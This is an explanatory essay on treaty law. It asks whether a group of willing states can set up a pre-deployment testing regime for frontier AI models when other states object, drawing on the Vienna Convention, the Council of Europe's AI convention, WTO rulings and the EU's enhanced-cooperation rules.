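# Agreements among willing states on frontier AI testing, and whether every state must consent

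## Consent, consensus and veto in international agreements

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies develop these models, most of them in the United States and China. Several governments that host few or none of the developers now want common rules for testing the models before release. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to The Next Web's news report *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their call raises the legal question of whether some states may set up a testing regime for frontier AI if other states object.

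States that want to agree on frontier AI testing can generally make a treaty without the consent of every other state. An outside state's objection has legal force only if the willing states have accepted a rule giving it that effect, in either an earlier treaty or the new one. Even without legal power over a testing regime, a state where the developers are based can make it very hard to run. A government that confuses the legal obstacle with the practical one may give up a regime it was free to start, or start one it cannot carry out.

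### Pre-deployment testing

Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its developer releases it. Governments do some of this testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute has built up a team for it since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says two years of tests covered cyber security, assistance with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, had run more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

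Access to the unreleased model matters partly because the developer can still repair a weakness, or hold the model back, if testers find it before release. After release, people may already be exploiting the weakness by the time testers find it.

It also matters because testers need more than an ordinary customer gets. The Decoder reports that developers give the American agency versions of their models with reduced guardrails. A normal model may refuse a dangerous request, so testers can't tell whether it could have carried the request out. The AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A government can't get these things by buying a subscription. The developer has to provide them, and the law of its host state governs both the developer and its models.

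The limits of testing affect how much a state should give up for it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that many proposals for international AI agreements would let test results decide whether a developer may continue developing or deploying a model, but they describe evaluation as an immature science. Small changes to the wording of a test can shift a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every capability that might cause harm. The UK institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is very different from helping a novice build a weapon.

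Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Safety Institute* (2023) reports that PauseAI, a campaign group, pointed to further gaps in testing. A model can leak, it can do damage inside the laboratory before deployment, and users can add or discover capabilities after testing. If other governments ask a host state to open up its developers' unreleased models, that state can fairly raise these gaps when it asks what it would get in return.

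### Who has to agree, and to what

Consent to be bound is the act, usually ratification, by which a state accepts a treaty's obligations for itself. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing a treaty that requires ratification shows that a state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and obliges it only to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state that signs such a treaty on AI testing therefore has no duty under it to test unless it ratifies.

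Consent to be bound is a state's acceptance of its own obligations, while consensus and unanimity are ways for a group to make a decision. A body decides by consensus when no state present formally objects. Unanimity is stricter because every state entitled to vote has to agree, though how abstentions count depends on the body's rules. A veto is one state's legal power to stop a decision that others want.

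A consensus rule does not always give each state a veto. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, which in the Assembly means without a vote. States may dislike particular paragraphs and still let the text through. If one of the 193 members asks for a vote, consensus fails, but the majority can still pass the resolution.

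Whether a consensus rule gives each member a veto depends on what happens after a member objects. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), an objection to certain decisions is final, because the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* requires members to take them "exclusively by consensus", with no vote to fall back on. Members cannot soften this requirement by rewriting their procedures. *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, points out that the treaty itself defines consensus and ranks above the rules of procedure.

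A plurilateral agreement is an agreement among more than two states that includes only some members of a wider group or some of the world's states. Dimitropoulos, Chen and Chaisse (2025), in *Plurilateralism*, reserve the term for binding agreements on a single sector that some members of an organisation or broader treaty make within that framework. The wider meaning suits frontier AI better, because the willing states might work inside an existing organisation or outside all of them.

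A treaty binds a state only if that state consents. This is a basic rule of treaty law, and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) states it outright. People often confuse it with the claim that no group of states may act without every state's consent, which is true only where a particular treaty requires that consent.

The principle that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it does not imply that every state must consent before others can make one. A state that refuses a treaty is already free of its duties, which is the protection the principle is meant to provide. Letting that state also stop its neighbours from taking on duties of their own would need a further justification. One can even argue that the principle supports the neighbours, since they too are asking to live by what they have agreed.

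The WTO agreement uses both consent and consensus. Its plurilateral trade agreements bind only the members that accept them and create neither obligations nor rights for the rest. But adding a new one to the official list requires a consensus of all members, so any member can block an agreement that would not bind it unless it accepted.

Outside such an organisation, an objection has only political weight. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groupings, as VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports. The ten signatories could adopt the declaration without China's agreement.

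A treaty can affect a state without binding it. If several large markets agree to admit only tested models, a developer in a state outside the group has to submit to tests or lose customers in those markets, even though its government has agreed to nothing. That government may feel that the group has imposed rules on it. Its legal complaint would need a basis other than the rule that treaties bind only states that consent to them, such as a trade agreement that the group's members have broken.

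### Four points at which a state can block the others

A hypothetical case with ten states, A to J, shows where a power to block a treaty can arise. A and B host every frontier developer. The seven states C to I want a treaty that requires pre-deployment testing. They are the core group, meaning the willing states that go ahead while others stay out. A and B oppose the treaty, and so does J, which has no developers.

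Suppose first that all ten states belong to an existing organisation, and the seven want to build the regime inside it so they can use its staff, budget and procedures. They then need permission to start, and whether they get it depends on the organisation's decision rule. The calculations below assume that all ten members are present and voting.

| Decision rule | What the seven need | Can they start against A, B and J? |
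|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 votes | Yes |
| Two-thirds | 7 votes | Yes, with none to spare |
| Three-quarters | 8 votes | No, they are one short |
| Consensus, with no vote if it fails | No formal objection from a member present | No |
| Unanimity | Agreement of all ten | No |

J, like A, can block a decision under the last two rules, even though it has no AI industry and nothing to submit for testing. Under the WTO's definition of consensus, only a member present at the meeting can object, so A, B and J could not block a decision if they all stayed away. The seven can instead make their own treaty outside the organisation. They would lose the use of its staff and budget, and would still be bound by whatever duties they owe its other members.

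Adoption is the next step, the formal act that settles the wording of the text. Under the default rules of the United Nations convention, every state that takes part in drawing up a treaty must consent to the text, except that an international conference adopts it by two-thirds of the states present and voting. If the seven invite all ten to a conference, their seven votes are just enough. If D, one of the seven, votes no, the text gets six votes out of ten and fails. If D abstains, six out of nine is exactly two-thirds, provided that the conference does not count an abstaining state as voting. The same two-thirds majority may choose a different rule, but if the seven choose consensus as a gesture to A and B, they give each of the three opponents a veto.

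Which states take part in the negotiations therefore matters as much as the voting rule. If only the seven draft the treaty, only they need to agree on its wording, but the host states may find it easier to reject a text they had no part in writing. If the seven outvote A at a conference, A loses only on the wording, because adoption settles the text without binding any state.

A treaty enters into force, and so binds the states that have ratified it, once the conditions chosen by its drafters are met. Multilateral treaties commonly require a fixed number of ratifications, and some also require that states of a certain category be among them, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection. If the testing treaty requires five ratifications, the seven willing states can bring it into force by themselves, even if two of them delay. If it requires eight, they need one of the three opponents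 to ratify as well. If it requires seven, including both host states, either A or B can block it indefinitely. If it has no clause on entry into force and all ten states negotiated it, the default rule requires all ten to consent.

If an agreement cannot enter into force until particular states ratify it, any of them can block it without objecting, simply by not ratifying. No meeting takes place at which the others could outvote it. Willing states may still want this condition because testing costs money and may annoy developers, and one state may not want to carry that burden while the others carry none. But the drafters create the veto by including the condition, and they could leave it out.

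Suppose the seven have a treaty in force that requires tests before release, but every model they want to test is on servers in A and B or belongs to companies under A's and B's law. A can forbid its developers to share unreleased models abroad, or just ask them not to. It can therefore obstruct the agreement at the fourth point, when the agreement is carried out, without needing a vote or a veto.

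Britain "is not home to any major AI developers", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and its institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026, the White House asked two developers to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, Britain announced that it would again have access before release, which NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes as a reversal. The British minister was confident of the new arrangement but conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any outcome will last.

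In the ten-state case, a consensus rule gives A and J the same veto during negotiations. Once the treaty is in force, J can do little harm, while A and B can each cut the testers off from a share of the world's frontier models. If A later joined, the treaty would be no more lawful than before, but the testers would have a route to A's developers. Without either host, the seven can still do some useful things, such as agreeing on test methods or testing models after release, but they cannot test an unreleased model unless someone gives it to them.

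### Open or closed, binding or political

An agreement is open if outsiders may join later, and closed if membership is limited to the founders or a list they have drawn up. Latecomers join by accession, which makes a state party to a treaty that others have negotiated and signed. A treaty may open accession to all states or only to some. If the text is silent, a newcomer can accede only if the negotiating states agreed to allow it or all the parties agree afterwards. In the second case, carelessly leaving out an accession clause would give each of the seven a veto over A's admission, the opposite of what they want.

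Keeping the treaty open to other states has few drawbacks for the seven at first, and it weakens the complaint that they have formed an exclusive club. It does not remove the complaint, because to join, A would still have to accept terms that others wrote, and A may hold out for a chance to renegotiate them.

Agreements also differ in whether they create legal duties. The parties to a treaty intend to create rights and obligations under international law, and they put them in writing. A political declaration records what governments want or intend to do. Whether a document is a treaty depends on what its parties intended, not on its title. The United Nations Treaty Collection gives two examples. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, between the United Kingdom and China, is a treaty, whereas the parties to the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment meant to declare aspirations.

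The Government of the Netherlands published the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on its website as a "diplomatic statement". The declaration opens by reaffirming a shared interest and a common responsibility, which is the usual language of a political text. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement set no timetable or sanctions and left the declaration open to new supporters.

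The seven states can issue a declaration without a conference vote, ratification or a threshold for entry into force, so a reluctant state has far fewer chances to delay them. A and B may even sign, since signing commits them to so little. But if C later stops funding its testers, or A tells its developers to stop cooperating, that state has broken no legal obligation under the declaration, and the others can only protest.

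A state that wants a binding duty sooner than a treaty could provide one can legislate at home without any other state's consent. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a statute on pre-deployment testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Such a law could bind developers that do business in Britain, but it could not oblige the United States to let an unreleased model leave the country.

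## When treaty law lets some states agree without the rest

A treaty among willing states cannot oblige the United States to share unreleased models if it has not joined, just as a British statute cannot. Because the treaty does not bind outsiders, the law places few conditions on the states that want to go ahead. The main rules are in the United Nations' Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and they become strict only when the willing states already share a treaty with the states that stay out.

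### A new testing treaty with no earlier treaty in the way

Take again the seven willing states, C to I, and suppose that no earlier treaty deals with AI testing. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that is not a party unless that state consents. A, B and J would therefore have no obligations or rights under a testing treaty among the seven. If the seven drafted the treaty alone, the other three would also have no say in its wording, because under Article 9 only the states that take part have a say in adopting the text.

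The seven can still offer A a part in the regime. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation if the parties intend a provision to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. A might refuse to join but agree in writing to one duty, such as telling the testers a month before any of its developers releases a frontier AI model. Under Article 37, changing or cancelling that duty would then require the consent of both A and the parties, unless they have agreed otherwise. If A wants to be able to withdraw without the parties' consent, it should write that into its acceptance.

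A treaty can give outside states rights more easily than it can impose duties on them. Under Article 36, the parties need only intend to grant the right, and the outside state is presumed to assent until it indicates otherwise. The seven could promise to warn every state when their testers find a dangerous capability, and J would have a right to the warning without signing anything. They could later withdraw the promise, unless they had intended it to be irrevocable without J's consent.

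Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind an unwilling state if the rule becomes customary international law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. If enough states required pre-deployment testing because they believed the law obliged them to, the duty might in time bind states that had never joined the treaty.

The host states would have a lot of influence over whether a testing rule became custom. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969), the International Court of Justice refused to hold West Germany to a treaty's rule for drawing boundaries at sea, because West Germany had not ratified the treaty and the rule had not become custom. The Court looked for extensive and virtually uniform state practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected. In frontier AI, those surely include the developers' host states.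 A custom of pre-deployment testing could hardly form against the practice of both the United States and China. Even if it did, a state that had consistently objected while the rule was forming could claim an exemption. The seven should assume that their treaty will bind only the states that join it.

### States outside the Vienna Convention

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has not ratified it, and France has not joined it. The convention's articles bind states that have not joined only where they also reflect customary international law. The US State Department says it considers many of the provisions customary, but its statement does not list them.

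Article 34 of the Vienna Convention is the most secure of these rules as customary law. Decades before the Convention, the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Free Zones* case (1932) that the Treaty of Versailles bound Switzerland, which was not a party, only to the extent Switzerland had accepted it. Much of the remaining law follows from the same principle. If a treaty cannot take away an outsider's rights, a group of states cannot take them away by making a second treaty among themselves, and an amendment cannot bind a state that has rejected it. Lawyers broadly accept these rules as custom, along with the main limits on agreements between some of a treaty's parties.

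It is debatable whether a state outside the convention must give written acceptance of an obligation under a treaty it has not joined, or must notify a treaty's other parties before making a side agreement with some of them. The two-thirds vote for adopting a treaty's text at a conference probably applies by default only to the convention's own parties, but this seldom matters because conferences usually adopt their own rules of procedure. A core group can avoid most of the uncertainty by following the stricter rule in each case.

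The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention, but the result is much the same as if it had. A testing treaty it has not joined does not bind it, and staying outside the Convention gives it no right to stop other states from making one.

### When the willing states already share a treaty with the others

Suppose all ten states are parties to an earlier treaty on AI, and the seven want stricter rules than it contains. They could try to amend it for everyone. Unless the treaty has its own amendment rule, Article 40 requires them to notify all the contracting states of the proposal, and each of those states may take part in the decision and the negotiation. The amendment then binds only the states that accept it. If a party refuses, the old text still applies between it and the others. No state has a veto under this default, but many treaties replace it with a stricter rule.

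The seven could also modify the treaty only among themselves, leaving it unchanged for the other three. Lawyers call this an inter se agreement. According to the scholarly commentary *Article 41. Agreements to modify multilateral treaties*, amending a treaty with many parties is extremely difficult and sometimes seems impossible, and one reason some parties prefer to act alone is that they want higher standards.

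Under Article 41, if the earlier treaty provides for inter se agreements, the seven may make one on the terms it lays down. If the treaty prohibits the change they want, they may not make it. If the treaty does neither, the agreement must meet two further conditions, and it is unlawful if it fails either.

One condition is that the agreement must not affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights under the treaty or the performance of their obligations. Suppose the earlier treaty entitles every party to a copy of each test report within 30 days and requires every party to publish a yearly summary of the reports. C and D may agree to send each other their reports within ten days. They may not agree to withhold the reports from J, which has a right to them, or to encrypt them in a way that stops J from writing its summary.

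The other condition is that the agreement must not modify a provision if departing from it would be incompatible with carrying out the object and purpose of the treaty as a whole. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the articles, gave the example of a disarmament treaty, whose central terms two parties cannot relax between themselves. The same reasoning could apply to AI testing. If the earlier treaty required every frontier AI model to pass tests before release, A and B could not exempt the models they sold only to each other, because a dangerous model released in A may harm people in all ten states. Stricter tests among the seven would not cause that problem. Article 41 therefore tends to favour groups that want to do more than the treaty requires over those that want to do less.

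The seven must also notify the other parties that they intend to conclude the agreement and how it would modify the treaty. Since this is notice of an intention, they must give it before concluding the agreement. The only exception is for a treaty that itself allows inter se agreements and sets a different rule on notice.

States that receive notice cannot veto the agreement. Article 41 sets no waiting period and does not make the agreement depend on their reply, so the seven may sign the day after A objects. A can still claim in its letter that the agreement damages its rights, and take that claim to whatever dispute procedure the treaty offers. But the claim succeeds only if the agreement fails one of the conditions, whereas a veto would let A stop the agreement without showing that it was unlawful.

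If the seven go ahead with an agreement that conflicts with the earlier treaty, Article 30(4) determines which treaty applies between each pair of states. Suppose the seven promise one another to keep their test reports secret from outsiders. C and D are parties to both treaties, so between them the later one prevails where the two conflict. A is a party only to the earlier one, so C still owes A its report within 30 days. If C withholds the report, it is responsible to A for the breach, and its promise to D is no defence. If C sends the report, it breaks its promise to D, and treaty law does not excuse that breach either.

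### A stricter testing protocol to the Council of Europe's AI convention

There is one existing treaty to which these rules could be applied, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Under the convention, parties must already take measures that "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before they are made available for first use, and again when they are significantly modified. This is part of a wider duty to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The words "where appropriate" leave each party a lot of discretion, and the convention does not set out which capabilities to test for, who does the testing, or what happens after a bad result.

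The convention's coverage of private developers is looser still. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), a guide to the treaty but not an authoritative interpretation of it, says that such measures may be voluntary. A host state could therefore ratify the convention and leave its frontier developers under a voluntary testing scheme.

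The convention also has exclusions that limit its use for frontier testing. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Governments test frontier models partly to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or weapons, so a government could well put some of that work under the security exclusion. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, a system developed through such research must in principle comply once it is made available, including in its design. A party can therefore require tests as a condition of release, but the convention is of little help with a dangerous model that a developer has not released.

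Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, traces much of this looseness to the negotiations, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. American officials wanted to regulate only public uses of AI, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them in seeking flexibility over private companies. Many EU governments preferred a flexible text with many parties to an ambitious one with few. They gave up little by this, since the EU's own AI Act would bind them anyway. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to make the treaty less effective, but also thinks the compromises made it easier for states around the world to join.

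So far this flexibility has brought signatures but almost no ratifications. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified, in May. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four governments had ratified the day after the October record, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

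Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is binding in form, but for now it works mostly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, while ratification may require a parliamentary vote or new domestic legislation.

Until the convention enters into force, Article 41 does not restrict agreements among a group of signatories. The article protects the parties to a treaty, and a treaty has no parties in the legal sense until it is in force. Signatories must still refrain from defeating the convention's object and purpose, but stricter testing would hardly do that. Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway could therefore conclude a testing treaty now without having to notify the other signatories under Article 41.

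Suppose instead that the convention enters into force and the same four states, having ratified it, want a stricter protocol. Amending the convention would be a poor way to get one, because an amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, and then takes effect only once every party has accepted it. This gives each party a veto, replacing the default rule in Article 40. The explanatory report describes the procedure as intended mainly for minor technical changes and suggests amending protocols for major ones.

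A separate protocol among the four looks lawful. The preamble refers to possible "further instruments" on specific issues, and Article 22 preserves each party's freedom to grant wider protection than the convention requires. Article 27, the clause on other agreements, is less useful. It entitles parties to keep applying agreements they have "already concluded" on the same matters, provided that they respect the convention's object and purpose, and according to the explanatory report, this covers agreements made before the convention. The four would do better to rely on Article 22 and, failing that, on the conditions of Article 41.

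They should meet those conditions, because the convention does not prohibit stricter tests and its purpose is to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If Switzerland ratified the convention but stayed out of the protocol, it would keep its seat in the Conference of the Parties and still receive the information that parties are to exchange "as appropriate". The four could not agree among themselves to take either away. Rules on testing models still in the laboratory would mostly cover something the convention does not regulate, so there would be nothing to modify. One can argue that a protocol that only adds duties never modifies the convention, so no notice is due, but sending notice would be easier than winning that argument.

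If the four adopted their protocol through the Council of Europe, they would have to follow its decision rules. A free-standing treaty would avoid those rules and let them decide whom to admit. Once the convention is in force, a non-member state that took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, which needs the unanimous consent of the parties. China is in that position, so any one party could keep it out. States that hope to bring a second host state into their testing regime one day should not copy this clause.

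Under Article 27, EU law governs relations between EU members on matters the convention covers, so a protocol that included France or the Netherlands would also have to fit EU law.

### An agreement that cuts into World Trade Organization rights

Article 41 is a general rule that a treaty can displace with its own rules on how it can be changed. In *Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015), the World Trade Organization's standing appeals tribunal, the Appellate Body, decided that WTO law displaces Article 41. Guatemala had complained that Peru broke WTO rules by charging an extra duty, which varied with world prices, on imports of rice, sugar, maize and dairy products.

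Peru based an unusual defence on a free trade agreement the two countries had signed in 2011, which said Peru could maintain its price system. Peru argued that they had thereby modified their WTO obligations between themselves, as Article 41 permits. The argument was weakened because the agreement had not entered into force.

The Appellate Body rejected the defence on broader grounds. It held that WTO law's own provisions on amending the agreements, waiving obligations and forming regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41. A free trade agreement that departs from WTO rules must meet the conditions WTO law sets for such agreements. The Appellate Body also found that Guatemala had not clearly given up its right to bring the complaint.

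Although Guatemala had signed the free trade agreement, the ruling may still protect countries that had not. WTO members generally have to extend the terms they give one member to all the others, so a bargain over duties between two members can divert trade from countries that never agreed to it. Sending such bargains through the WTO's own procedures also lets those countries see what is happening. That is a reasonable ground for a stricter rule in trade, but it would be a much weaker ground for stopping a few states from testing AI models more thoroughly.

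For a testing treaty, the ruling matters only where the treaty interferes with trade rights. If the seven agree to test models and share the results, they take no trade rights from any other WTO member, and WTO law gives A no say. But C and D might agree that each may block the other's untested models, even where WTO law forbids it. If D later complained, C could not count on Article 41 as a defence. C's position would be weaker still if it blocked A's models, because A had agreed to nothing and kept all its WTO rights under the ordinary rule of Article 30(4).

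A market-access condition, which admits a product only if it meets the importing state's requirements, may still be lawful under exceptions in WTO law. The seven would have to rely on those exceptions, because an agreement among themselves cannot justify the condition.

### A non-binding memorandum

Governments often cooperate through a memorandum of understanding, which, like a political declaration, usually creates no legal duties. If the seven use one for testing, Article 41 does not require them to notify anyone, because a memorandum cannot legally modify a treaty.

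The seven states must still keep to their existing treaties. If C withholds a test report it owes A under an earlier treaty, it breaks that treaty whether it acted under a second treaty, a memorandum or no agreement at all. If C blocks imports from A because a memorandum encourages it to, A can bring the same WTO complaint as before, and the memorandum gives C no legal protection.

Drafters also have to make sure that their text is actually non-binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that Qatar and Bahrain had made a binding agreement in the signed minutes of a meeting, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended to conclude one. The Court looked at the terms of the minutes, which listed commitments the two governments had accepted. Careful drafters of a memorandum on AI testing therefore write "will" instead of "shall" and state explicitly that the memorandum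 creates no obligations under international law.

A memorandum is attractive to an American administration because it does not need the two-thirds Senate vote that the US Constitution requires for a treaty, but the next administration can abandon it just as easily.

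## Veto rules in the European Union's flexibility clauses

European governments can sign a memorandum on AI testing without anyone's permission, but they need permission to use the European Union's institutions and law-making powers. The treaties among the EU's 27 members set the conditions in flexibility clauses, which let some members of an organisation cooperate more closely than the others. The EU's first general clauses gave a veto to every member that stayed out. The members have since removed that veto in most fields but kept it in foreign and security policy.

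The European Commission proposes laws. Ministers from every member state vote on them in the Council, in most fields jointly with the European Parliament. Presidents and prime ministers meet separately as the European Council. Ministers in the Council normally decide by qualified majority, which under the treaty text in *Materials European Union Law* means at least 55% of the members (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four members, so no single state, however large, can block such a decision.

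### Amsterdam let one member stop the vote

The Treaty of Amsterdam, which EU governments signed in 1997, created a procedure called closer cooperation. The consolidated treaty lists its conditions (European Union, 1997). The group of states using it had to include at least a majority of the members, which meant eight of the fifteen at the time. The group could use the procedure only as a last resort and had to let other members join later. The cooperation could not affect the "competences, rights, obligations and interests" of the states outside. Once it was running, every member state could take part in the discussions, but only those in the group could vote.

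Before any of that, the group needed the Council's authorisation, which a state outside the group could block. The Council decided by qualified majority. But under the rule for economic and social matters, which the Jean Monnet Center's *Provisions on Enhanced Cooperations* reproduces, any government could prevent the vote by declaring that it opposed authorisation "for important and stated reasons of national policy". The Council could then, by qualified majority, refer the question to the heads of state or government. They had to decide unanimously, so the others could try to persuade the objecting state's leader but could not overrule the objection. The same rule applied to police and criminal justice matters.

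The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Closer cooperation*, says the Court of Justice would prevent abuse by deciding whether a government's reasons were important enough. But in a joint paper before the next treaty, Germany and Italy called the wording about important reasons vague and said it did not limit a government's freedom to block the others. Their view seems more realistic, because a government only had to give a reason and call it important, and a lawsuit over that reason could easily have lasted until the other states lost interest in the project.

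No group of states had used the procedure by the time governments revised it. The veto may have discouraged them, but they also had little time to try, because the Amsterdam Treaty had been in force for less than two years when governments signed its successor.

The Treaty of Amsterdam did not extend closer cooperation to foreign and security policy. According to EUR-Lex, the treaty's drafters thought constructive abstention already gave members enough flexibility there. A member that formally declares a constructive abstention does not have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the Union.

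### What Nice removed and what it kept

The Treaty of Nice, signed in 2001, abolished the veto over starting a group in economic and social matters and in criminal justice. An objecting government could still ask for a discussion in the European Council. The question then went back to the ministers, who could authorise the group by majority, according to EUR-Lex's *Enhanced cooperation*. In Hansard (2001), the record of the British parliament, the government describes the change as replacing a "last resort veto" with an appeal clause.

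The Treaty of Nice also set the minimum size of a group at eight members, however large the Union became. Germany and Italy had suggested that number. Eight was a majority of the fifteen members at the time but less than a third of 27, so enlargement made it easier to assemble a group.

A smaller edit also helped core groups. The Amsterdam Treaty protected outsiders' interests as well as their competences, rights and obligations, but the Nice text (European Union, 2002) drops the word "interests". A state whose companies expect to lose business from a project has an interest at stake, but the project may not infringe any of its rights.

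In foreign policy, the Treaty of Nice allowed groups of member states to act together for the first time, but only to carry out policies the Union had already adopted, and never in military or defence matters. Any member could still insist that the leaders decide such cases unanimously.

### The Lisbon rules

The present rules for the procedure, now called enhanced cooperation, come from the Treaty of Lisbon, in force since December 2009. Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) requires at least nine participants and keeps the condition of last resort, under which the Council must establish that the Union as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period. The details are in *Institutional and Financial Provisions*, Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

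The nine states that want to cooperate first ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission must explain any refusal, but the states cannot force it to make a proposal. If it makes one, the Parliament must consent and the Council must authorise the group by a qualified majority of all member states. The Lisbon Treaty removed even the option of referring the matter to national leaders, so outside foreign policy no single hostile government has a special power to delay the start, though the Commission and the Parliament each do.

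| | Amsterdam | Nice | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum participants | A majority of members | 8 | 9 |
| Can one outsider stop the start in most fields? | Yes | No, but it can demand a discussion by leaders | No |
| Can one outsider stop it in foreign policy? | Procedure not available | Yes | Yes |
| Who votes once it is running? | Participants | Participants | Participants |

A qualified majority of all members is still hard to get. Nine states that want to go ahead need at least six others to vote for a project those six do not intend to join, and the states in favour must together represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The six have little reason to refuse if the project does them no harm, but more if it will keep their companies' products out of nine markets.

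Once the Council has authorised the group, all 27 governments may discuss its measures, but only the participants vote. If the treaties require unanimity on the subject, it is required only among the participants, so each of them can veto a measure. They can remove this veto under Article 333 by agreeing unanimously to switch to qualified majority voting, except in military and defence matters. In 2013 the Council authorised eleven members to create a tax on financial transactions, and a decade later they still had not agreed on one.

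Other member states can join at any time if they accept the measures already in force. In most fields the Commission has four months to confirm a new participant, and a state it rejects twice can appeal to the participating states in the Council. The founders therefore cannot easily keep out a state that meets the conditions.

The rules for foreign and security policy differ at each of these stages. Under Article 329(2), the Council must authorise the group unanimously, so any of the other 26 governments can veto a project that one state proposes. Participants must also vote unanimously to admit a state that wants to join later. Since the Lisbon Treaty, a group may go beyond carrying out existing policy and may deal with defence. In the few cases where ministers may decide foreign policy by qualified majority, Article 31 TEU keeps a version of the Amsterdam brake, which a government can use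 for "vital and stated reasons of national policy".

### Automatic authorisation in criminal justice

The Treaty of Lisbon also added an emergency brake for criminal justice laws, which lets an objecting state stop a law from applying to itself without stopping it for everyone. The brake in Article 82(3) TFEU covers minimum rules on criminal procedure, such as the rights of suspects and whether courts in one country admit evidence from another, and the one in Article 83(3) covers the definitions of crimes and their penalties.

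A government that thinks a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can have it referred to the European Council. The referral suspends the legislative procedure, and the leaders then have four months. If they reach a consensus, the draft goes back to the ministers. If they don't, and at least nine members want to proceed on the basis of the draft, those members notify the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and authorisation is automatic under the treaty. It requires no Commission proposal or Council vote, though the members still have to pass the directive itself by the usual procedure.

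The Treaty of Amsterdam also sent objections to the leaders, but if they disagreed, the group could not start. Under Articles 82 and 83, disagreement among the leaders allows nine states to start. The objecting state keeps control of its own criminal law but cannot stop the others from changing theirs.

Article 86 TFEU has a similar shortcut for creating a European prosecutor, which otherwise requires unanimity. Twenty member states used it in 2017 to found the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. Most proposals on AI testing would fall under ordinary product rules, which have no such shortcut.

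### Permanent structured cooperation in defence

Articles 42(6) and 46 TEU let a group of member states start permanent structured cooperation without unanimity, even though it concerns defence, where one would expect vetoes. Members that meet higher military standards and make binding commitments to one another notify the Council that they intend to take part. Within three months, the Council decides by qualified majority whether to establish the cooperation and which states participate. The treaty sets no minimum number of participants. The participants admit newcomers by qualified majority but take most other decisions unanimously among themselves.

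In December 2017, 25 of the then 28 members set up the cooperation. Denmark joined in 2023, leaving only Malta outside. Its participants run joint projects on subjects ranging from military transport to cyber defence. A project to test AI for weapons or military command might fit the clause, but rules on when a company may release a commercial model would not, because the clause is about members' military capabilities.

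### Spain and Italy against the unitary patent

Spain and Italy's opposition to a single patent for the whole Union tested the limits of enhanced cooperation. The Commission had proposed the patent in 2000. Article 118 TFEU requires a unanimous decision on the languages of such a patent, and the two governments opposed a plan that favoured English, French and German. In November 2010 the Council recorded that it could not agree. The following month twelve members asked to proceed without the others. Thirteen more joined them, and in March 2011 the Council authorised all 25 to create the patent without Spain and Italy.

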